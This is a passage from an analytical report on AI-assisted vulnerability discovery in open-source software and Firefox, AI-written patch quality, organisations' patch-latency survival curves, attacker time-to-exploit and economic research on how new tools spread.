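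According to Anthropic's figure, maintainers have fixed about one in eight reported findings. That share is still low, but more than half of the reported entries entered the ledger after early September, so many maintainers had little time to fix them. Some reports also describe flaws that do not need a security fix, as happened at curl.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a reply from a German technology site, makes the broader objection that the ledger covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. It leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. That is a large omission, since partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May. VulnCheck's 217 is therefore a poor measure of the whole project. But the update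 gives no total for the vulnerabilities partners fixed, so nobody can calculate a better measure from the published figures.

Both critics have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and KIberblick's publisher runs its own small AI scanner. The publisher checks each finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. This is some evidence that careful checking gets more flaws fixed, though it comes from only 15 projects.

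Anthropic gave three reasons in May: the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had barely begun, it was missing fixes released without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. The first reason no longer applies to the reports sent by then, because their 90 days ended in August. But maintainers are still overloaded, and Anthropic has the same problem. In October it wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity". OSS Scanner avoids that bottleneck by leaving the checking to maintainers.

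### Firefox and radare2

Some maintainers have much more help than others. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has a security team and a large engineering staff. When Anthropic was checking its first Firefox findings one by one, Mozilla encouraged it to send all of them in bulk without validating them. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in Firefox 148.

Mozilla then built its own system on top of its existing automatic testing tools. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes many temporary machines working in parallel, each searching one file for flaws and running test cases to prove them. Mozilla connected this search to its process for removing duplicates, assigning bugs to engineers, and testing and releasing fixes. It regards the whole system as specific to Firefox, so another project could copy the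 search tool but not the rest.

Firefox 150, released in April, contained fixes for 271 bugs that Mozilla had found with Claude Mythos Preview. That is more than all the fixes marked in Anthropic's ledger. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and others tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla does not usually build exploits to test its severity ratings, and an attacker generally has to combine several bugs to take over a computer, as with Chrome.

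radare2, a free toolkit for analysing compiled programs, has more than a million lines of code and is largely the hobby of one developer, who writes as pancake. He asked to join OSS Scanner in October. Two weeks later, at one in the morning, he received 372 reports with reproducers, and he spotted no false positives among them. The project's rules call for publishing and fixing any known vulnerability within 24 hours. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) he recounts that he asked his employer, the security company NowSecure, for a couple of weeks to work on them, and fixed about 200 in four days with the help of several AI models.

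His AI agents also searched for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. The original 372 reports grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign. Writing advisories became so much work that he built a separate program to manage them.

As pancake's response to 372 reports shows, a lone maintainer can fix many flaws quickly if he has expertise, paid time and good AI tools. But his results cannot be compared directly with those of Mozilla's hundred engineers, because Mozilla counted fixes it had shipped to users, whereas pancake counted flaws fixed in the code. The flaws probably also differed in difficulty, and a faulty change to Firefox would affect far more people.

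Both accounts also come from projects that wanted the reports and had people to deal with them. A maintainer whose employer refuses time off for the work, or who has lost interest, is less likely to write about it. Such cases may be common, since maintainers had not responded to 1,452 of Anthropic's reports by 2 November, although some were recent.

### AI-written patches

If AI could also write reliable patches, the shortage of maintainers would matter much less. In a study for the password-manager company 1Password, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested whether it can. They gave six recent vulnerabilities to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, using the access that each company gives verified security users. The flaws were in Google Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, the message broker Apache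 ActiveMQ, and two tools for working with AI, Spring AI and Gemini CLI.

Maintainers had already fixed all six flaws, so the researchers could compare each AI patch with the real one. In some attempts the model had one try, in others it could revise its patch after running a check, and in others it could explore freely. The researchers also varied the instructions and the accuracy of the information in them. Both models then graded every patch, and the researchers excluded attempts in which a model had tried to look up the real fix.

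A patch counted as a success only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate across the scenarios. Mierczuk and colleagues had predicted that AI would fail to fix the flaw, or would create new ones, more than 30% of the time, and they found the results more worrying than expected. Many patches covered only some of the vulnerable code. Others added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying mistake in place.

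The researchers deliberately chose flaws whose real fixes were complicated, and six such cases can't show how often the models would fail on ordinary bugs. The AI graders may also have made errors, and the developers of both models have since released stronger ones. But pancake found the same faults in the patches that came with his 372 reports. The patches often treated the symptom and not the cause, ignored design decisions, or left similar bugs nearby. At curl, a few suggested patches were almost exactly right, but most fixes still took human effort.

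Results from companies that fix their own code look better. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, an older model than the one in the 1Password study, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies being able to change their own code without going through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. However, the figure does not show how many of these patches would have met the 1Password standard.

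The evidence is consistent if AI greatly speeds up the work of someone who knows the code but cannot yet replace that person. Mierczuk and colleagues largely agree and recommend tight limits on the models and oversight by skilled engineers. Without a machine-checked proof, someone has to judge whether a patch is correct. Accepting a bad patch can be worse than waiting, because the maintainers close the report and users think they are safe.

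Sometimes the best fix is a redesign that prevents many flaws at once. After researchers escaped Firefox's protected area several times by tampering with shared templates for program objects, Mozilla froze those templates by default. Mozilla later saw in its logs that the AI had repeatedly tried this route and failed.

### More fixes to install and more clues to read

Where maintainers keep up, users receive many more fixes. Firefox 159 contained 167 security patches in late October, according to Arghire (2026) in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. Palo Alto Networks, which makes network security equipment, put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release in the spring. One Firefox update takes the same effort to install whether it fixes three flaws or 167, so a customer's work does not grow in proportion to the number of fixes. It grows when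 suppliers release updates more often, as Mozilla has done since September, and when many suppliers do so at once.

CVE counts can exaggerate the increase because Mozilla has changed how it reports bugs. It used to group many internally found memory bugs under one CVE and now publishes a separate advisory for each, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*.

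Each fix also gives attackers information, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program and look for the mistake that the change corrects. Advisories make this easier, and some entries on Anthropic's dashboard name the exact file and line. Mozilla reduces the risk by keeping the details of security bugs private until most users have received the update. The software industry usually publishes a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

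curl has gone the other way for lesser flaws. Since 20 October it has handled vulnerabilities of low and medium severity in public from the start. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) invites anyone to comment on whether a report describes a real vulnerability and how serious it is. This brings in help that the maintainers badly need, but attackers can read the report before a fix exists. That seems a reasonable trade for trivial flaws, so long as the maintainers judge severity correctly.

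Attackers do not appear to have used these clues much so far. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 CVEs it has traced to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the flaws were never very dangerous. The low number may also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that some attacks have gone unnoticed.

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier thought that AI favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla can do both because it maintains Firefox, which normally updates itself. The curl maintainers can release a fix just as promptly, but copies built into televisions and cars stay unpatched until the manufacturer updates them, as happened with OpenSSL after Heartbleed.

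## From a released fix to patched machines

Once a supplier has released a fix, most of the remaining delay is on the customers' side. The delays of 7 and 50 days in the worked example were made up, but there are records of real ones because many organisations pay for vulnerability scanners. These programs check machines for known flaws and record when each flaw first appears and when it is gone.

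In records from late 2021 to the end of 2025, organisations fixed most flaws in the KEV catalogue within about a month but left some open for a year or longer. They did worse in the final year, before the AI models of 2026, though how much worse depends on the counting method.

### Clocks, units and unfinished repairs

Patch latency depends on the date from which it is measured. Suppose a supplier releases a patch on 1 March and CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 6 March. The clinic's scanner first checks the affected computer on 20 March, and the contractor installs the patch on 27 March. The latency is 26 days from the patch's release, 21 from the KEV listing and 7 from detection. Latency measured from detection shows only how fast an organisation acts on flaws it has found, so an organisation that rarely scans can appear to patch quickly.

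Repair time also depends on whether it is measured per machine or per company. If a company with 100 affected laptops patches 90 of them by day 9 and the last on day 60, the typical laptop was patched within 9 days, but the company took 60. The longer figure is the better guide to whether an intruder can still get in, because one unpatched system can be enough. Intruders got into Equifax through a single application it had overlooked.

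Average repair times can be very misleading when they count only completed repairs. Suppose a firm has ten machines that share a flaw. It patches eight on day 5 and the other two on day 100, so its average is 24 days. The next year, another flaw affects the same machines, and the firm patches eight on day 5 but never patches the other two. Its average falls to 5 days, although it is now worse protected.

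A survival curve avoids this problem by following every affected machine from the start, whether or not anyone ever patches it. Medical researchers use such curves to show the share of patients still alive after each month of a trial. In patching, the curve S(t) gives the share of machines still unpatched after t days. The imaginary firm's curve drops to 20% on day 5 in both years. It reaches zero on day 100 in the first year and stays at 20% in the second.

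The area under the curve is the average time a machine has spent exposed. It is 24 days for the first year. It is also 24 days for the second year by day 100, but it keeps growing for as long as the two machines stay exposed.

### Fewer flaws fixed everywhere

The best-known figures come from the American telecoms company Verizon, which collects data on break-ins and patching from many contributors every year. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026), the patching figures cover more than 13,000 organisations, and the median organisation had 16 KEV vulnerabilities to fix, up from 11.

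The 43 days are counted from detection and probably cover only the flaws that organisations fixed everywhere. If fewer than half of all flaws were ever fixed everywhere, a simple median over all of them would not exist, and 43 days would underestimate how long a typical KEV flaw survives somewhere in an organisation.

These figures imply about 4.2 full repairs per organisation in both years (38% of 11 flaws in the earlier year and 26% of 16 in the later one). The calculation is rough, since it applies a percentage for the whole sample to the median organisation. But it suggests that organisations completed about as many full repairs as before and fell behind because they had more to do.

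Over the same period, attackers relied more on software flaws. Exploits were the way in for 31% of the breaches where Verizon knew the entry point, up from 20% a year earlier, and overtook stolen passwords for the first time. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers put this down more to trouble with patching than to attackers' use of AI. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it. Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, which investigates a different set of break-ins, had already found exploits to be the most common way in for five years running, and put their share at 32% in 2025.

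### The share still open

Verizon drew part of its patching analysis from Qualys, a company that sells scanning and patching software. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) describes the underlying data in more detail. The data consist of 1.01 billion records from four November-to-October years and cover only flaws in the KEV catalogue. Each record, or instance, is one flaw on one machine, so a server with three KEV flaws counts three times.

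The table shows the share of instances still open at various times after CISA listed the flaw.

| Days after KEV listing | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Instances in total | 68.7 million | 120.8 million | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |

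The first column is a poor basis for comparison because CISA had just launched the catalogue. Organisations improved at every point from the second year to the third, then lost those gains in the fourth. At day 28 in the fourth year they had 184.3 million instances open, compared with 79.8 million a year earlier.

The last curve is almost flat at the end. Between day 280 and day 364, the open share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%, which leaves about 47 million instances that hardly anyone was still fixing. Qualys blames old system designs, unclear ownership, restrictions on when staff may change a system, and a lack of automation. It also mentions systems too critical to interrupt. These explanations are plausible, but they are Qualys' interpretation, since the curve doesn't show why the flaws stayed open.

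This remainder accounts for a large share of total exposure. Joining the published points with straight lines gives an average exposure of about 68 days per instance in the first year after listing, up from about 50 the year before. Roughly half of those 68 days fall after day 91, when only a fifth of instances are still open. Faster patching in the first week would therefore leave much of the exposure in place.

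The almost eightfold growth in instances over four years is harder to interpret. Qualys' main text attributes the growth in repairs to both more vulnerabilities and wider coverage of organisations, but its appendix says the number of organisations grew only modestly and the main cause was more exposure at each one. Instances are also a poor measure of work, because a single update that fixes three KEV flaws on 1,000 laptops closes 3,000 instances, and an administrator may need to make only one decision to send it out. Verizon's count of separate flaws at the median organisation rose by 45% in the last year, while Qualys' instances rose by 78%.

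Some of the decline may also come from measuring repairs from the date CISA lists a flaw. If CISA lists flaws sooner, an organisation that patches as fast as before will look slower. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, from another security company, shows the median time to KEV listing falling from 8.5 days to 5. Organisations closed 16.6% of instances before listing in 2023–24, but only 12.1% in 2024–25. Qualys credits these early repairs to organisations that deliberately pick out the flaws attackers are likely to use. Routine monthly or automatic updates would also produce early repairs, though, and sooner listing leaves less time for either kind.

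The detection clock supports this suspicion for the first week. On that clock, the share of instances open at day 7 rose from 58.3% the year before to 60.2% in the latest year. That is about 2 percentage points, compared with 8 on the KEV clock. Slower detection could produce the same pattern, so earlier listing is only one possible explanation. Neither is likely to explain much of the rise in the share open at day 364, from 5.1% to 9.0%, because starting the clock a few days earlier makes little difference after that long.

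### How nine days can become 43

Among the instances that organisations closed, the median time from detection to repair was 9 days in both of the last two years. This figure is for single machines, while Verizon's 43 days is most naturally read as the time an organisation takes to repair all its affected machines, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

Simple arithmetic shows how large that difference can be. Suppose an organisation has n machines with a flaw, and each has a one-in-two chance of getting its patch in any 9-day period. The chance that a given machine has its patch by day t is 1 − 2^(−t/9). If the machines are independent, the chance that all of them have it is

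(1 − 2^(−t/9))^n.

Setting this equal to one half gives the median time to finish, which is 9 days for one machine, 44 days for 20 machines and 65 days for 100. An organisation with 20 affected machines could therefore report both a median of 9 days per machine and a full repair after about six weeks, with the same patching process producing both figures.

The close match with Verizon's figure is partly luck. Verizon and Qualys describe different but overlapping sets of organisations, and real machines are not patched independently, because one postponed maintenance window can delay many of them at once. Both medians probably leave out flaws that nobody finished fixing.

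That omission explains how the median could hold steady while the survival curve got worse. On the KEV clock, the average time for completed repairs fell slightly, from 37.6 days to 36.5, but organisations closed only 91.1% of instances, down from 96.4%. The average leaves out the rest, just as the imaginary firm's average left out its two forgotten machines. Qualys' head of threat research argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) that defenders worked at the same speed while their load grew. This is true of the repairs they completed, but when the unfinished ones are included, the average instance was exposed for about a third longer.

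### The claim of a speed limit

In IT Brew's *By the numbers*, Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's report, goes further and says that patching faster is now impossible: "We have reached the speed of light." According to Abbasi, the report itself is more cautious and suggests only that the data may be a first measurement of such a limit. Qualys also uses the speed-of-light comparison. Counting from detection, 58% to 63% of instances were still open after a week in each of the four years, despite new tools and pressure from regulators.

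The share of instances fixed in the first week stayed near 40% while the number of instances rose almost eightfold, so organisations closed roughly 26 million instances within a week of detection in the first year and 210 million in the last. This counts against a theory of overloaded staff. If people could handle only a fixed amount of work, the share should have fallen sharply as the load grew.

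A fixed schedule would explain the pattern better. If flaws turn up at random times, a company that installs patches once every 30 days will fix about 23% of them within a week, whether there are ten flaws or a thousand. Companies that patch some machines weekly and others monthly would fix a larger share in that time. Qualys names maintenance windows, testing and the order of installation among the causes. These slow patching, but managers set many of them and can change them.

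Large differences in repair time between kinds of machine also count against a universal limit, and suggest that repair speed mostly reflects current practice. In a separate set of 52 well-documented KEV flaws, Qualys found median repair times consistently below 14 days for endpoints, the laptops and other devices that people use directly, even for flaws with more than 12 million instances. Automatic patching is common on these devices. For servers and network equipment, the median was often several months.

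Still, Verizon's figures give the claim some support. They imply that the median organisation fully repaired about four flaws in each year, even though the number of flaws rose. The two sets of evidence are consistent if sending an update to thousands of ordinary machines scales well but dealing with the last few does not. For an old server, somebody has to find the owner, agree on a time to restart it and check what depends on it. More flaws mean more of this work, and automatic updates do little to shorten it.

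Qualys, which sells such software, concludes that organisations need software that confirms which flaws an attacker could actually use and then repairs them with little human involvement. Its published curves combine many organisations, so they do not show how much faster organisations patch when they automate. The endpoint figures do suggest, though, that automation helps where a failed update is easy to reverse. Pinto advises putting more effort into limiting what attackers can reach, for example by segmentation. That advice makes sense for machines that are patched slowly, even if the limit he describes on patching speed is only a habit.

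### When attacks begin

Patching speed matters only relative to the speed of attackers. The most quoted measure of attacker speed is Mandiant's time to exploit, the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack. Attacks that come before the patch count as negative. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the average at −7 days for 2025. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

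Some patches can arrive in time even when the average is negative. If attackers first used six flaws 25 days before the patch and another four 20 days after it, the average would be −7 days. Users of the first six products could not have patched before the attacks began, but users of the other four would have had almost three weeks to do so.

The average also covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes the sample for 2023, when the average was 5 days. Of 138 exploited flaws, 97 were zero days, which attackers used before a patch existed, and 41 were n-days, which they first used afterwards. Attackers were most likely to first use an n-day within a month of the patch, and had used nearly all 41 within six months. Kutscher does not give the number of flaws behind the 2025 estimate.

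An increase in zero days cannot by itself explain the fall in the average since 2023. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026) counted 100 exploited zero days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The average could also have fallen because attackers used zero days for longer before the patch, or began exploiting n-days sooner. Better investigation would also lower it by dating the first attack earlier. AI does not seem to have been the main cause. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that attackers used AI for research, deception and malware, but attributed the great majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and system failures.

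For each of its 52 flaws, Qualys compared how long attackers took to exploit it with how long the average organisation took to patch it, counting both from public disclosure. Attackers had used 26 of the flaws before disclosure and three on the day itself, leaving 23 that defenders could start patching before the first attack. The average organisation was slower than attackers on about 46 flaws (88%), so it patched only about six before the first attack. Qualys chose flaws with a complete attack history, so the set probably contains unusually many famous and heavily attacked ones.

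The table gives four of the slower cases, all in software or equipment that runs behind the scenes.

| Product with the flaw | First known attack, days from disclosure | Median days to repair | Average days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco IOS XE, software for network equipment | −30 | 232 | 263 |
| Apache ActiveMQ, a message broker | −15 | 530 | 459 |
| Spring, a framework for Java programs | −2 | 49 | 266 |
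| Oracle WebLogic, an application server | 71 | 125 | 242 |

WebLogic is the most discouraging case because defenders had 71 days' warning. Criminals later used the flaw to install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's servers. Faster exploits did not cause that failure, and a delay would have prevented it only if attackers had waited for most of a year.

The first known attack can also come long before most organisations are in danger. State-backed groups were the first to exploit Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document, about 30 days before its disclosure. One of them used it against Tibetan organisations. Russian military intelligence then used it against hundreds of Ukrainian targets, and ordinary criminals and ransomware gangs adopted it later. A typical company was probably safer in the first weeks than in the following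 months. By day 91, the average affected organisation still had not fixed 65 of its roughly 400 vulnerable machines.

Patching remains useful after a zero-day attack. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before the patches of July 2025, and at least three more did so afterwards. An organisation that patched promptly was exposed to the earlier groups but could avoid the later ones.

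### A week instead of a month

The survival curve gives a rough idea of how much defenders lose when attackers get faster. Suppose widespread attacks on a newly listed flaw used to begin 28 days after the KEV listing and now begin after 7. The shares still open at day 7 and day 28 must come from the same curve, because mixing curves would distort the result. Qualys's curve for calendar year 2025 has 63.0% open at day 7 and 11.9% at day 90, whereas its November-to-October curve has 68.1% at day 7 and 20.6% at day 91. Qualys says that figures may differ slightly because of the different dates, but the gap at three months is large.

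On the November-to-October curve, 68.1% of instances are open at day 7 and 35.0% at day 28. For any single flaw, each instance is one machine. If attackers arrived at day 7 rather than day 28, they would therefore find 681 of 1,000 affected machines with average delays open instead of 350, or 1.95 times as many. Across all KEV flaws in the data, the number of open instances would rise from 184.3 million to 359.1 million.

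Attackers' timing matters more here than the recent decline in patching. That decline, between the third year and the fourth, raised the share still open at day 28 by 8 percentage points. Moving the attack from day 28 to day 7 raises the share open when it arrives by 33 points. To offset the earlier attack, organisations would have to patch as much in one week as they now do in four.

CISA lists a flaw only after someone has used it, so the 7 and 28 days in this calculation stand for the arrival of widespread attacks, and Mandiant's −7 days cannot simply replace them. Twice as many open machines would not necessarily mean twice as many break-ins, because, as in the exposure model, the number of break-ins depends on how many of those machines attackers have time to reach.

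### What the records leave out

None of the patching data go beyond December 2025, and Verizon's stop in October. Verizon notes in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that its data predate the latest AI models. The figures are best read as showing where defenders stood at the start of 2026. Organisations were already falling behind before the surge in Firefox fixes that April.

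Many more fixes need not lengthen the KEV queue in proportion, because attackers ignore most vulnerabilities. Of the 48,172 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, Qualys counted only 357 (0.74%) that were remotely exploitable, had working demonstration code and had been used in real attacks. The whole KEV catalogue held 1,517 vulnerabilities in February 2026, about one in 200 of all vulnerabilities ever published.

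The number of published flaws is also a poor guide to the number of dangerous ones. Published flaws rose by 21% between 2024 and 2025, while Qualys' count of dangerous ones rose by 64%. The AI discoveries of 2026 may so far have raised the published count more than the dangerous one, since VulnCheck knew of attacks on hardly any of the flaws it had traced to Anthropic's work. If that continues, AI will add far more to routine patching than to urgent patching. Routine patching can still delay urgent repairs at already overloaded organisations.

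A firewall, segmentation or a switched-off feature may stop an attacker from using an open KEV flaw. The survival curves count these cases as exposed, so they overstate the number of machines an attacker could enter. But the KEV catalogue lists the flaws that organisations have most reason to fix quickly, and they probably take longer to fix others.

The organisations in the data are also unusual, because all of them have at least bought a scanner. Qualys has more than 10,000 subscribers, including most of the world's 100 largest companies. Some may patch more slowly than a small business, such as a shop with five self-updating laptops, because their systems are old and complicated. But an organisation with similar systems and no scanner would probably do worse. The clinic's ultrasound machine would not appear as an open instance on these curves, because nobody has scanned it.

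## How new tools spread among organisations

Organisations without a vulnerability scanner might still buy one or adopt an AI tool instead, and research on older inventions gives some idea of how long that could take. Economists and sociologists who study diffusion, the spread of a new tool or practice through a population, have found that late adopters often catch up, which supports the hope that equal access will eventually protect everyone. But they have also found that people who could get the same tool at the same time took it up years apart, and that some never did.

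### Hybrid corn

The best-known economic study of how new tools spread is about hybrid corn. Breeders make it by crossing different strains, and it yields about 15 to 20% more than ordinary varieties. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted S-shaped curves to the share of corn land that farmers in each area of the United States planted with it. The share rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached a ceiling. Griliches could therefore describe the spread in each area by its start date, speed and ceiling.

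Areas of the United States differed widely in when farmers began planting hybrid corn, how fast they switched and how much of their corn land they eventually converted. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) dated the start from the year when hybrids covered 10% of an area's corn land. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Farmers in and around Iowa also switched fastest once they had begun. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, but their share had levelled off at about 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota.

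Southern farmers started late because breeders had to develop hybrid corn separately for each locality, and good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the areas with the largest markets. A farmer in Alabama who ordered Iowa seed in 1936 would have got a plant bred for a different growing season. Similarly, an AI tool that scans source code is poorly suited to the clinic, which owns no code.

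Griliches found that differences in profit explained much of the variation in how quickly hybrid corn spread and the level at which its use settled. The percentage gain from hybrids was similar everywhere, so farmers with high yields and large fields gained the most corn. In the dry western areas, hybrid seed did not pay on the poorer land, so it made sense that use settled at a low level there. Farmers also learned faster where hybrids were more profitable, because a large improvement is easier to notice. Almost no farmer planted all his land with hybrids the first time.

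Sociologists thought this explanation left out too much. In an earlier edition of his textbook, *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) called it "ridiculous" to treat economic factors as the only predictors of the speed of adoption. He cited research on hybrid sorghum in Kansas, where the crop's fit with farmers' existing practices and values mattered more than profit. Griliches' claim was narrower than this criticism suggests, because he accepted that education and personality could determine which farmer adopted first, but thought such differences largely averaged out between regions. *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (Dixon, 1980) re-examined the question with newer data and better methods, and Rogers concluded from it that profit and fit complement each other. Individual differences matter a good deal for cyber defence, because a clinic that has not patched its systems is still vulnerable even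 if most organisations in its region have patched theirs.

### Early and late adopters

Rogers divided adopters into five groups by when they take up an innovation. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority and the last 16% laggards. These percentages come from Rogers's assumption that adoption dates follow a bell curve, which he cut at fixed distances from its average. The last 16% would be laggards even if everyone adopted within a week, so the scheme cannot show how long the last group will take to adopt.

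Earlier adopters tend to have more education, higher social status and larger farms or companies. Among 1,207 Brazilian farmers interviewed in 1966, the innovators had the largest farms and the most contact with outside advisers. Wealth makes it easier to survive a failed experiment, but successful early adoption also makes people richer, so the correlation does not show which comes first. Rogers warns against blaming laggards for being late. Someone with little money may need to be nearly certain that a new idea will work before risking anything on it.

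Firms also take a long time to adopt new tools. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied twelve important innovations in the coal, steel, railway and brewing industries. In his model, the share of remaining firms that adopt an innovation in a given period depends on how many firms have already adopted it, how profitable it is and how large an investment it needs. According to Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, it took 5 to 10 years on average for half the firms in an industry to begin using an innovation. Profitability and the cost of the investment accounted for about nine-tenths of the differences in how quickly innovations spread.

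Mansfield studied only twelve innovations, most of them expensive equipment. His results suggest that an AI subscription should spread faster, because it costs far less than a steel mill. But to be protected, the clinic also needs staff time and an inventory.

Organisations also take time to deploy a tool fully after adopting it. In Mansfield's study of 30 randomly chosen railways, more than 70% took over eight years to switch completely from steam to diesel locomotives, and 10% took over 14. If 60% of a group of equal-sized firms adopt a security measure and each adopter installs it on half its machines, the measure protects only 30% of the group's machines.

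Mansfield's later summary, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that large firms tend to start using an innovation sooner than small ones, even when it is equally profitable for both. But firms that start late tend to replace their old methods faster once they have begun. A clinic that adopts a tool in 2029 may therefore finish switching to it more quickly than a hospital that began in 2026, perhaps because others have already solved the early problems.

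### The knowledge needed to use knowledge

Profit only partly explains why two firms with the same opportunity respond differently, because a firm must first recognise the opportunity. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge. They argue that this ability depends mostly on related knowledge the firm already has. They cite an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students with no programming experience.

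A firm has to spread this knowledge among people who can understand one another. Suppose an AI tool warns the clinic of a serious flaw in a component of its booking system. The contractor understands the flaw but needs the practice manager to say which evening the system can be down, and the manager cannot tell whether the flaw is urgent. Cohen and Levinthal point out that relying on a few experts may fail if the people they report to lack the background to use the information.

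Hiring someone gives a firm only part of the knowledge it needs, since much of that knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and people learn it by working there. Cohen and Levinthal also describe an extreme outcome they call lockout. A firm that stops investing in its absorptive capacity in a fast-moving field may no longer recognise when a new development matters, and catching up becomes more expensive, so it invests even less.

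Cohen and Levinthal wrote about research and product development and tested their theory on firms' research spending, so it may not apply fully to routine patching. Their theory also allows for outside knowledge that anyone can use without special expertise, in which case a firm's own research doesn't help it use that knowledge. AI could bring much of cyber defence closer to that case by explaining a flaw in plain language and preparing the fix. The clinic would then need less technical knowledge, but it would still need to know its own machines.

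### Equal access at different speeds

A logistic curve, the kind of S-curve that Griliches and Mansfield used, shows what equal access can and cannot do. Let P be the share of organisations that have adopted a tool, K the ceiling and b the speed. The rate at which the share grows is

bP(1 − P/K).

Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to learn from, and slow again near the ceiling because few potential adopters remain. If the share starts at P₀, then after t years it is

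P(t) = K / (1 + ((K − P₀)/P₀) e^(−bt)).

Suppose two groups of organisations get access to the same security tool on the same day, and 2% of each group adopt it at once. The fast group has an adoption speed of 2 per year and the slow group 1 per year. The table compares them, first with a ceiling of 100% for both and then with the slow group's ceiling lowered to 60%. All the numbers are invented.

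| Years after access | Fast group | Slow group, ceiling 100% | Gap in points | Slow group, ceiling 60% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 | 2.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 13.1% | 5.3% | 7.8 | 5.1% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 52.7% | 13.1% | 39.6 | 12.2% | 40.5 |
| 3 | 89.2% | 29.1% | 60.1 | 24.6% | 64.6 |
| 4 | 98.4% | 52.7% | 45.7 | 39.2% | 59.2 |
| 6 | 100.0% | 89.2% | 10.8 | 56.0% | 44.0 |
| 8 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 1.6 | 59.4% | 40.6 |
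| 10 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.2 | 59.9% | 40.1 |

If both groups eventually reach the same level of adoption, the gap between them grows to about 60 percentage points in the third year and almost disappears by the eighth. The slow group takes about four years to go from 12% to 88%, a pace that Griliches scored as 1.00 on his scale and that is not unusually slow by historical standards. But the average organisation waits 3.9 years in the slow group and 2.0 in the fast one, and attackers can use the extra two years.

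With a ceiling of 60% for the slow group, the gap shrinks after the third year but settles at 40 points. Speeding up the slow group would bring it to 60% sooner, but no higher. Closing the gap would require a change for the remaining 40%, such as a version of the tool that suits their systems.

The two slow columns are nearly identical for the first two years, at 13.1% and 12.2% in year two. Early adoption figures therefore cannot show whether a group will catch up or stop at a lower ceiling, though the two outcomes eventually differ greatly.

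The speed and ceiling of adoption also change in practice. Metcalfe notes that products improve and prices move while an innovation spreads, so its adoption curve need not be logistic. Rogers gives the example of the pocket calculator, which fell from about $250 in 1972 to about $10 within a few years. Griliches later described time in his own curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that the curve tracks adoption over time without explaining what drives it. Better or cheaper AI tools could therefore raise both the speed and the ceiling of adoption among the slow group.

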